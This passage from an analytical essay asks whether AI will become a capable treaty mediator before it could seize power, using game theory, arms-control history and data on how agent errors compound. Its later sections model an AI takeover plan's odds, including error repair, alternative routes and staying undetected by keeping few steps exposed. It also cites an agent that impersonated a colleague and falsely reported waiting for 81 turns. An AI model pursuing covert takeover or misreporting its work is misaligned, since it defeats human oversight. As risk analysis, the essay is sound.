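| Language model with memory | 80% | 54.8% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 71.3% | 68.8 |

The plain language model reached agreement three times out of four but met fewer than half of its targets. The five agents rank in the same order on both measures, so Kong and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of agreements. But TACTIC's agreement rate was only ten percentage points higher than the plain model's, while its rate of meeting targets was nearly 28 points higher, so most of its advantage in meeting targets must have come from making better deals.

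A second experiment suggests that TACTIC's better deals came from its memory of how earlier deals had turned out. Kong and colleagues ran TACTIC through 20 games in a row, alongside a version with the same language model and planning method but no memory between games. Both began with scores of about 58. By the last three games, the version without memory had reached 65.2 and the full version 73.2.

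*TradeWar* doesn't measure how many moves ahead its agents looked, so it can't show that good deals need deeper search. It does show that an agent has to predict more than the other side's reply, including whether an exporter can deliver, how excluded suppliers will respond and what the trade will do to prices. The results arrive late and mixed up with the effects of other deals. TACTIC learned to make these predictions from the results of its own deals over 20 games of five simulated years each. No real mediator will get a century of experience under rules that stay the same. *TradeWar* fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that better knowledge of the world makes longer plans worthwhile.

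The scores are limited evidence. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and it earned the lowest share of possible profit of the nine models in Liang and Xu's experiment. A current model might foresee many of these failures without any special memory. Kong and colleagues designed both the simulation and the agent that did best in it, and they warn that the two may suit each other unusually well.

Even so, *TradeWar* exposes a weakness in the argument that AI mediators will come long before AI usurpers. That argument considers only how the parties reach a deal, which takes a few rounds of offers. People manage this with little lookahead, and language models now manage it almost every time. But a settlement also has to work when the parties carry it out, and for that a mediator needs a good model of the world beyond the negotiation.

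A treaty is also much more complicated than any of these games. In most of the games, two parties bargain over one price or one contract and know exactly what each outcome is worth to them. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), AI agents reached agreement in at least 93% of two-party negotiations. When three parties had to divide things fairly, only 4.2% of the attempts succeeded, and Albayaydh and Zhao consider those results unusable.

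A government also contains more than one player. In the river dispute, the downstream minister may accept a revised draft that parliament then rejects. A careful mediator would consider the parliamentary vote as well as the minister's reply, and what the upstream government would do if parliament rejected the draft. That makes five moves instead of three, and with twenty options at each move, the number of possible lines rises from 8,000 to 3.2 million. This is still far fewer than the 10<sup>13</sup> lines in the takeover story when the AI plans every stage at the outset. But whether the treaty works will also depend partly on things no player controls, such as how much rain falls in the mountains, and a mediator can't predict those by searching more moves ahead.

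## Agreements that must hold for decades

The upstream state will be most tempted to break the river treaty in dry summers, when it will want to keep the water it promised to release, and it will face that temptation repeatedly over fifty years. Any claim that bargaining is a short-horizon task must account for this, because a settlement that one side abandons in the first drought is worth little, however quickly the two sides reached it. Nearly all the bargaining experiments end before either side would be tempted to break the agreement.

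### When a bargain is worth keeping

Game theorists treat the problem as a game that two states play again every year. Each state can keep the bargain or break it, and three payoffs matter:

- *R*, the reward, is what a state gets in a year when both keep the bargain.
- *T*, the temptation, is what it gets in a year when it breaks the bargain and the other side keeps it.
- *P*, the punishment, is what it gets in a year when neither keeps it.

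*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. Suppose that after any violation, both sides stop cooperating for good. As in Jiang and colleagues' model of planning, each year's delay multiplies a payoff by a discount factor, here written δ. The factor is low for an impatient government, or for one that doubts the relationship will last. Keeping the bargain is worth *R* / (1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

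δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, a state that breaks the bargain gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. The threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Discount factor | Value of keeping the bargain | Value of breaking it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | Break |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Either |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | Keep |

A government needs little foresight to apply this test, but the mediator drafting the treaty needs more, because the treaty has to pass the test every year. Suppose a severe drought raises the upstream state's temptation from 5 to 9. The threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A government with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the treaty in ordinary years and break it in the drought, even if it expected every later year to be normal. So the mediator has to design for the worst year, though it needn't know when that year will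 come.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon uses a version of this test in which a cheating state receives the temptation payoff only until the other side detects the violation and responds. The discount factor therefore applies to the length of that delay. With the payoffs above and a government that discounts the future at 10% a year, the bargain holds if the other side can respond within about seven years. Better inspection shortens the delay, so it can keep even a fairly impatient government from cheating.

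Lopsided deals are harder to enforce. If the two states get 4 and 2 a year instead of 3 each, the state that gets 2 has a threshold of 0.75. But if that state would suffer more without an agreement (a *P* of −1), its threshold falls back to 0.5. A mediator therefore has to know how each side would fare if the deal collapsed, now and in later years.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

Fearon's main point is that caring more about the future makes cooperation easier only at the enforcement stage. States must first agree on a deal, and the more they care about the future, the more reason each has to hold out for better terms.

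In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals, and each state prefers a different one. Each holds out until one gives in, and both bear the costs of having no agreement in the meantime. The winner collects the difference between the deals for as long as the agreement lasts, so the prize grows as the future matters more. Waiting also becomes less of a sacrifice. If neither side gives in at once, the average wait is

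(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* and *y* are the yearly values of the two deals to the first state, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and *r* is the rate at which both discount the future. In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are both 5, and *r* is 10% a year. The average wait is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that year. If *r* is 2%, the formula gives an average wait of five years and an 18% chance of agreeing within the first year.

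Fearon also considers states that don't know each other's costs. A state then holds out partly to prove that it can. With the costs he uses, the average wait is roughly 1/*r*, or about ten years at a discount rate of 10%. To end such a standoff, an AI mediator would need to find out how long each side could really hold out, which both have reason to exaggerate. Planning further ahead wouldn't be enough by itself.

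The model allows only two deals, but real negotiators can usually split the difference. Fearon acknowledges that when many compromises are possible, in theory a longer future may or may not cause more delay, depending on what the parties know about each other.

Case studies offer some support for the emphasis on terms. Fearon cites several, including one of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, in which governments argued mainly about who should give way and worried little about cheating. But such studies can make enforcement look easier than it is. If governments expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no reason to negotiate seriously, so researchers who study serious negotiations won't see those cases.

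### Promises from a state that is growing stronger

So far the payoffs and the balance of power have stayed fixed, apart from the drought. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a problem that arises when the parties expect power to shift. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to credibly promise that it won't exploit its strength later. Its rival may then prefer to fight now, even though both would do better under a lasting peace.

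Suppose two states share an oil field that yields 100 a year, and the winner of a war would take all of it for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the field is worth 1,000. Each side would lose 50 by fighting. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 450 to either. But one state is declining, and in a year its chance of winning will be only 20%. Fighting will then be worth just 150 to it, so its rival will need to offer no more than that to keep the peace. Even if the rival hands over the whole 100 this year, the declining state can expect only 100 + 0.9 × 150 = 235 from peace, which is less than the 450 it can expect from fighting now. A permanent equal split would be worth 500 to each state, but the rival would have no reason to keep to it once it was stronger.

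If the same decline takes six years, at five percentage points a year, the two states can avoid war by dividing the oil afresh each year. The declining state needs 90 in the first year, 85 in the second, down to 65 in the sixth, and 15 a year after that. Each division depends only on the balance of power that year and the next. A mediator could therefore manage the slow decline by looking one year ahead, but looking further ahead would not make the promise credible in the fast decline.

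*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI. It argues that such commitment problems, more than uncertainty about the other side's strength, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The conclusion depends on how suddenly AI would change the balance of power. A gradual change would be more like the six-year decline, in which a bargain was possible every year.

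### Clauses that replace foresight

Drafters rarely try to write terms that will suit every year of a long agreement. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied the alternatives in a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security, and most date from 1970 to 1999. The table combines figures from *(Re)discovering the continent* and *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, two chapters of Koremenos's 2016 book on the design of international law.

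| Feature | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Fixed term | More than half, including over 80% of economic agreements |
| Right to withdraw | 70% |
| Escape clause | 19% |
| Monitoring | Just over half |
| Procedure for settling disputes | About half |
| No fixed term, right to withdraw or escape clause | About 6% |

A fixed term shortens the period that an agreement's drafters have to plan for at once. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided coffee exports among the producing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. Koremenos thinks the dispute would have been intractable without a fixed term. Because the agreement was temporary, the producers could accept one division for a few years without settling whose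 forecast was right. They changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

In Fearon's model, states also agree sooner when the gains from cooperating won't last as long, which fits the coffee case. But a short agreement leaves less future cooperation to lose, which makes cheating more attractive unless both sides expect to renew. Each renewal also gives them a new chance to hold out for better terms.

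An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation in difficult circumstances without leaving the agreement. In the drought described above, the upstream government would break the treaty because it gained 9 by doing so and only 3 by complying. If a clause let it release less water that year, raising its gain from complying to 6, it would have just enough reason to stay. The mediator has to anticipate droughts in general and decide what counts as one. A loose definition would let the upstream state declare a drought every summer. Koremenos notes that drafters guard against such abuse with details such as whether a party needs approval to use the clause.

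Phased concessions reduce what a party can gain by cheating at any one time. Suppose two states agree to destroy weapons that are each worth 60 to their owner, and whose destruction is worth 100 to the other side. If they destroy them all at once, a state that cheats keeps 60 and has no future exchanges to lose. If they do it in ten equal steps, a state that cheats at the first step keeps 6 and gives up nine more exchanges worth a net 4 each, or 36 in total. Near the end a state that cheats has little left to lose, so the parties need some other continuing benefit, such as trade, to give them a reason to complete the last steps.

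Finally, the parties can set up a standing commission to deal with questions the drafters didn't foresee. *Final Provisions*, a chapter of a Commonwealth guide to drafting investment agreements, states that most treaties have a body to administer them. Such bodies may be less common elsewhere, since the typical agreement in Koremenos's sample doesn't create an intergovernmental body.

Koremenos also found that fixed terms are more common where the future is harder to predict, which suggests drafters choose them deliberately. But the sample contains only agreements that states reached, so it can't show how many disputes no clause could have helped resolve.

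### New START

The United States and Russia used nearly all of these devices in New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. They signed it in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set a term of ten years, with an extension of up to five more. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Each side had seven years to reduce its deployed warheads to 1,550, and a joint commission could discuss any new kind of weapon.

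The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, some of which let inspectors count the warheads on a missile of their choice. The United States and Russia both announced that they had met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline. They agreed to extend the treaty in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States didn't respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

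The two countries have not replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. But in late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should already have begun, and predicted that they would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

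Part of the difficulty is that power has shifted outside the treaty. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035 and consider two-power treaties structurally inadequate. Trump said before the summit that China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for halting its own build-up. Under Fearon's model, this dispute over terms could last a long time.

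In 2010, New START's negotiators wrote limits that both sides met, without having to foresee the war in Ukraine or the size of China's arsenal. The treaty didn't restrict warheads in storage, so the limits were easy to reverse. That made them less risky to accept, but it also means that both countries can put stored warheads back on missiles now that the treaty has ended. A fixed term spares negotiators from having to predict the distant future, but it can't ensure that the parties will be willing to negotiate when the term runs out.

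### Which settlements need long foresight

All these clauses turn one long promise into several shorter ones. They work well if the parties can undo a mistake at the next review, and if neither side becomes so strong before then that it no longer needs the other's consent. Coffee quotas met both conditions, as do many agreements on tariffs and fishing. A mediator can handle such agreements by planning one review period ahead, even if cooperation lasts for decades.

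Under the river treaty, the two governments can revise the water shares every five years, but they can't easily lower a dam once it is built. The mediator therefore has to consider how climate and population might change over decades when it proposes the dam's height, but it can look much less far ahead when it proposes the water shares. It could reduce the planning needed by proposing a lower dam that the upstream state could raise later, at some extra cost.

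Other settlements depend on a concession that changes the balance of power and is hard to take back. Rebels who hand over their weapons at the end of a civil war may be unable to recover them if the government breaks its promises. A mediator has to predict before the handover what the government will want to do afterwards. A mediator who foresees the danger still needs a way to remove it, such as peacekeepers or a phased handover in which the government also gives something up at each step.

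An agreement to limit the development of advanced AI could be among the hardest. A country that pauses can start again, but it may not regain the lead it gave up. If AI progress is fast enough, a secret violation could change the balance of power before the next review, or even before inspectors discover it. An AI that was good at drafting trade agreements might not be ready to mediate this one, although this is the agreement governments would most need help negotiating before any AI could take over.

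## How errors add up over many steps

The case for expecting AIs to become capable mediators before they can seize power depends heavily on errors compounding, since the invented takeover has a chain of 200 dependent steps and the river treaty has only 90. But compounding can be ruinous or almost harmless, depending on how often an AI makes mistakes and whether it can repair them.

### The simplest model

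Suppose an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, its reliability doesn't change as the task goes on, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest task the AI can complete at that rate:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, because 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps.

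| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing the 90-step treaty | Chance of completing the 200-step takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.008% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 69 | 40% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 91% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 98% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and emphasises its hopeful side. Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets an AI complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

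The takeover plan's extra length matters only over part of this range. At 99% reliability per step, the treaty is three times as likely to succeed as the takeover, but at 99.9% the two are nearly level. The required success rate can matter far more. If an even chance is good enough for the treaty, because both governments check the result, the AI can make about one error in 130 steps. If a takeover has to work 99% of the time, the AI can make only about one error in 20,000 steps. An AI willing to accept even odds of a successful takeover could make about one in 290.

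### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The simple model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing at the next step is the same however far the AI has come. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tested this assumption against METR's data on how AI success rates fall as tasks get longer. The model fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

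With a constant hazard rate, an AI has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does. If it has a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The task length it can complete 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% length, and the length it can complete 99% of the time is about a seventieth. METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord thought was within the margin of error of the predicted third. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that AI agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

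People didn't fit the pattern. About half of them succeeded at tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would therefore predict 6% success at twelve hours, but more than 20% succeeded.

Ord gave up the constant rate for AI as well in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). What convinced him was a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. If *T* is the length that an AI completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

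0.5<sup>(*t*/*T*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. The estimate for people was 0.37. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but *k* had hardly changed.

| Task length | *k* = 1 (constant hazard) | *k* = 0.6 (AI models) | *k* = 0.37 (people) |
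|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the 50% length | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% length | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

An AI is therefore more likely to complete very long tasks than the simple model implies, and less likely to complete short ones. Suppose an AI has an even chance of completing the treaty's 90 steps, and that the model applies to steps as it does to hours. Its chance of completing a 200-step takeover is 21% if *k* is 1 and 33% if *k* is 0.6. For a 2,000-step takeover, the chance rises from about one in five million to 1%, which is still low but gives much weaker protection.

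A falling hazard rate may mean that AI repairs its mistakes, but mixing easy and hard cases has the same effect. Ord raised this possibility for people in 2025. If some people are much better than others, the weaker ones fail early and the remaining group looks more reliable. The same can happen with tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half a 10% risk. The average risk is 5.5% at the first step. After 50 steps, almost every surviving attempt is at one of the easier tasks, and the average has dropped to 1.1% without any mistakes being repaired. METR's data also come from comparing tasks of different lengths rather than recording when agents fail within a task. So a *k* of 0.6 is a useful description of success rates but weak evidence that agents recover from mistakes.

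The data also leave the 99% length very uncertain. METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, which Hamilton found slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves nearly agree about tasks that AI completes half the time, but the Weibull's 99% length is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. For an AI with a 50% length of sixteen hours, a Weibull with *k* at 0.6 gives a 99% length of about 50 seconds. Twenty times that is roughly a quarter of an hour. Testing can't easily show which is right, because an AI that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 2% of the time differ by about one failure in every hundred attempts. Telling them apart would require a great many short tasks, and a few badly written tasks could spoil the comparison. Ord calls these lengths "deeply uncertain". If a takeover would have to be almost certain to work, time horizons measured at 50% are a very unreliable guide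 to how close AI is to managing one.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

An AI can fail at a long task because its plan is bad or because it carries out a good plan badly. To isolate the second kind of failure, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers thus supplied both the plan, which was the sequence of words to look up, and the knowledge needed to carry it out.

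Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. The models also became less accurate on individual steps as the task went on, so the hazard rate here was rising.

The models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to include more or fewer errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The model made more errors when the record contained more. They call this self-conditioning, and much larger models were prone to it too. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a run of wrong answers, another wrong answer is probable.

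Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and looked for the most it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, couldn't get beyond six. Under the simple model, GPT-5's result amounts to about one error in 10,000 steps. That is still twice the error rate that a near-certain takeover would allow, and adding numbers is much easier than anything in politics. But GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and it managed more than ten times as many steps as the invented takeover contains. The experiment makes it unlikely that length alone will stop AI from carrying out a long plan, but it doesn't measure how reliable AI would be at steps that are individually difficult.

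### Why long runs break down

In more realistic work, the decline is often abrupt. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* lengthened tasks and found that success held up or fell gently at first, then dropped sharply. Beyond that point, a larger share of the failures were derailments that an agent couldn't recover from, rather than local slips. Planning errors were especially damaging because they tended to come early and later steps depended on them. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data, so there was nothing to restore when the move failed.

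This pattern is hard to reconcile with a hazard rate that falls from the first step onward. METR's smooth curve may be an average over kinds of work where performance collapses at different lengths. The experiments also used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may handle much longer tasks before their performance collapses.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, review 27 papers on the failures of AI agents and find similar problems. Web agents that succeeded at 40% to 50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks came in the middle of a longer history, even though the information they needed was still available. They mostly lost track of the original goal or got stuck repeating themselves.

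A run that derails may have very little wrong with it at first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The paper also describes a simulated vending business in which every model had some runs that derailed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. An average success rate hides the split between runs that go well and runs that derail. If 40% of runs derail and the rest go well, a supervisor who spots the derailments early can restart those runs.

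Agents seem bad at noticing when they have derailed. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the first fault that mattered. Where they could measure its position, the fault typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so the error came back in another form.

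Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake again.

We can't tell from these figures how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failures and so leaves out any agent that fixed its mistake and finished the job. An AI model annotated the sample without a human check, although its findings were within one step of earlier human judgements 59% of the time. The study is most useful as an account of how recovery fails, because it shows that an agent can have the evidence it needs to correct a mistake and still carry on.

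### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A long secret plan would require an AI to pursue the same end through thousands of decisions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out whether AI failures look more like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like confusion. They gave models the same tasks again and again, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

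error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

Bias is the error a model makes consistently, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has only bias, while one whose readings scatter around the true weight has only variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when all the error is bias and 1 when all of it is variance.

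Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, whether the tasks involved science, general knowledge, programming or AI safety. Harder questions tend to take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

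If that were right, it would give strong reason to doubt that AI could carry out a long takeover plan. But *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by LessWrong user RobertM, points out that the measure is only a ratio. A model that almost never makes a mistake can still score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a rock scores as perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

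*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between longer and shorter attempts. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The extra inconsistency might then come from the questions rather than the models.

Both criticisms are sound. They leave only a correlation between long attempts and inconsistent errors. That correlation doesn't show how many errors a more capable AI will make, and a consistent mistake makes a chain of 200 steps fail just as surely as a random one.

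The paper's experiment with averaging matters more for the lead. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the model o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. A mediator can do something similar by writing many drafts and letting the governments choose. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of being acceptable to both, ten drafts give a 97% chance that at least one is. Hägele and colleagues note that this kind of averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because it's usually impossible to undo them and try again.

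### Which mistakes can an AI take back?

Recovery is easy to add to the simple model. If an AI makes an error at each step with probability *e*, and it or someone else repairs a fraction *r* of those errors before they do harm, the chance of completing *n* steps is

[1 − *e*(1 − *r*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps with 1% errors |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
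| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. An AI that makes errors fairly often can therefore still finish long tasks, as long as something catches and repairs them.

Negotiation is unusually good at catching errors because each government reads the drafts independently and has every reason to look for faults. The mediator can then withdraw a bad draft. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of their failed runs, more than any other safeguard they considered. They estimated this from the records and didn't rerun the agents with a reviewer.

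Experiments also support using outside checks. Albayaydh and colleagues report that when asked for travel plans that met many requirements, GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time and stronger reasoning models about 10%. Reasoning models working with separate programs that checked the plans reached about 65%. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

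An AI planning a takeover couldn't ask the people best placed to object. It could have copies of itself check the plan, but copies with the same information and habits may well miss the same mistakes.

An AI attempting a takeover would still get some feedback. Many steps in a takeover scenario are ordinary, such as earning money or making itself useful, and an AI that fails at one of them can often try again. Other steps may allow no second attempt, above all the final seizure of power. Suppose the 200-step takeover has a 1% chance of error at each step and the AI repairs 90% of its errors. The takeover then succeeds 82% of the time. If the AI can't repair errors at ten of the steps, the success rate falls only to 75%. But if those ten steps are also hard, with a 10% chance of error each, it falls to 29%, and the ten steps lower the chance of success more than the other 190 combined.

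The number of steps in a plan is therefore a poor measure of how well compounding errors protect people. A short plan of hard, irreversible steps can be less likely to work than a long plan of easy, repeatable ones.

Mediation has irreversible steps too. A mediator that accidentally reveals the lowest offer one side would accept can't make the other side forget it. The parties can also correct only the mistakes they notice. They will notice an unfair share of the water, but may miss a clause that will fail in a drought twenty years later. A mediator's advantage in repairing errors therefore applies more to reaching an agreement than to making it last.

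### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost any event look unlikely, including events that later happen. Yudkowsky advises against the practice altogether, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains why, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied 75%.

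One mistake was to estimate the chance of passing each later stage without considering what passing the earlier ones would show. If Trump had already passed four stages, he would probably be a stronger candidate than he looked in August. Another mistake was to treat every stage as necessary, when a clear lead in delegates made the last one irrelevant. People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so the product falls with each stage they add.

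Linked failures can greatly change the chance of completing every step. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be well suited to takeover, with a 99.9% chance of success at each step, or badly suited, with a 97% chance. Using the average of 98.45% for each of 200 steps gives a 4% chance of completing them all. But the well-suited AI would succeed 82% of the time and the other almost never, so the overall chance is 41%. The same mixing can make a hazard rate appear to fall.

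Alternative routes matter just as much. A plan with five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 3% chance of succeeding overall. That rises to 51% if the AI has three independent routes through each stage, each with a 50% chance, and needs only one of them to work.

The best-known dispute about this in AI concerns Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which divides the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises. They include claims about what people will build and how hard it will be to align, so they are not steps an AI carries out, but the arithmetic is the same. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%.

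The AI researcher Nate Soares objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%. Multiplied together, six such premises give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%, whatever the evidence. Soares suspected that this explained much of Carlsmith's answer. When he tried the exercise himself, he got 77% with three stages and about 69% with six, though his views had not changed in between. He also pointed out that survival can be divided into stages. If it requires twenty years to prepare (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a careful research culture (60%), the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

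Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to go a particular way. Someone is very unlikely to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, and dividing that prediction into parts correctly shows why. The stages need to match the claim. If a hidden factor links them, such as Trump's talent for campaigning, it should be a premise itself. Carlsmith described his estimates as lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, but he didn't think the premises missed many of the likely routes.

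Carlsmith is right that multiplication is sound when every stage is necessary and each probability takes the earlier stages into account, but Soares is also right that people find the second condition very hard to meet. A calculation that makes takeover look almost impossible because it has 200 steps therefore deserves little trust unless it also considers what the failures have in common and what else the AI could try. The same correction makes settlements look easier, since a mediator has alternatives too. It probably raises the estimated odds of a settlement more, because a government that rejects one package can still accept another, while a failed attempt to seize power may alert people and close off the AI's other options.

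## Staying undetected over many steps

An AI that fails at an ordinary step can often try again, but it may get no second chance if people discover that it is trying to seize power. They could shut it down, look for whatever else it had done and stop trusting its copies. An AI mediator doesn't run this risk, because the governments asked it to mediate. The need for secrecy may therefore be a bigger difference between the two tasks than the number of steps.

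### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose a plan has *n* exposed steps, meaning steps that could reveal it, and each carries a detection risk of *d*. If the risks are independent, the plan stays hidden with probability

(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This is the formula for compounding errors, with the chance of detection in place of the chance of error. If *d* is 1%, a plan with 100 exposed steps has a 37% chance of staying hidden.

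| Exposed steps | Chance of staying hidden, 0.1% risk per step | 1% risk per step | 5% risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 2,000 | 14% | Two in a billion | Almost zero |

An AI that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete the invented 200-step takeover 82% of the time, not much less often than it would complete the treaty. If each step of the takeover also carries a 1% risk of detection, the chance of success falls to 11%. Making fewer errors would barely help, since even an AI that never made a mistake would stay hidden only 13% of the time. But if only 20 of the 200 steps carry the detection risk, the takeover succeeds 67% of the time.

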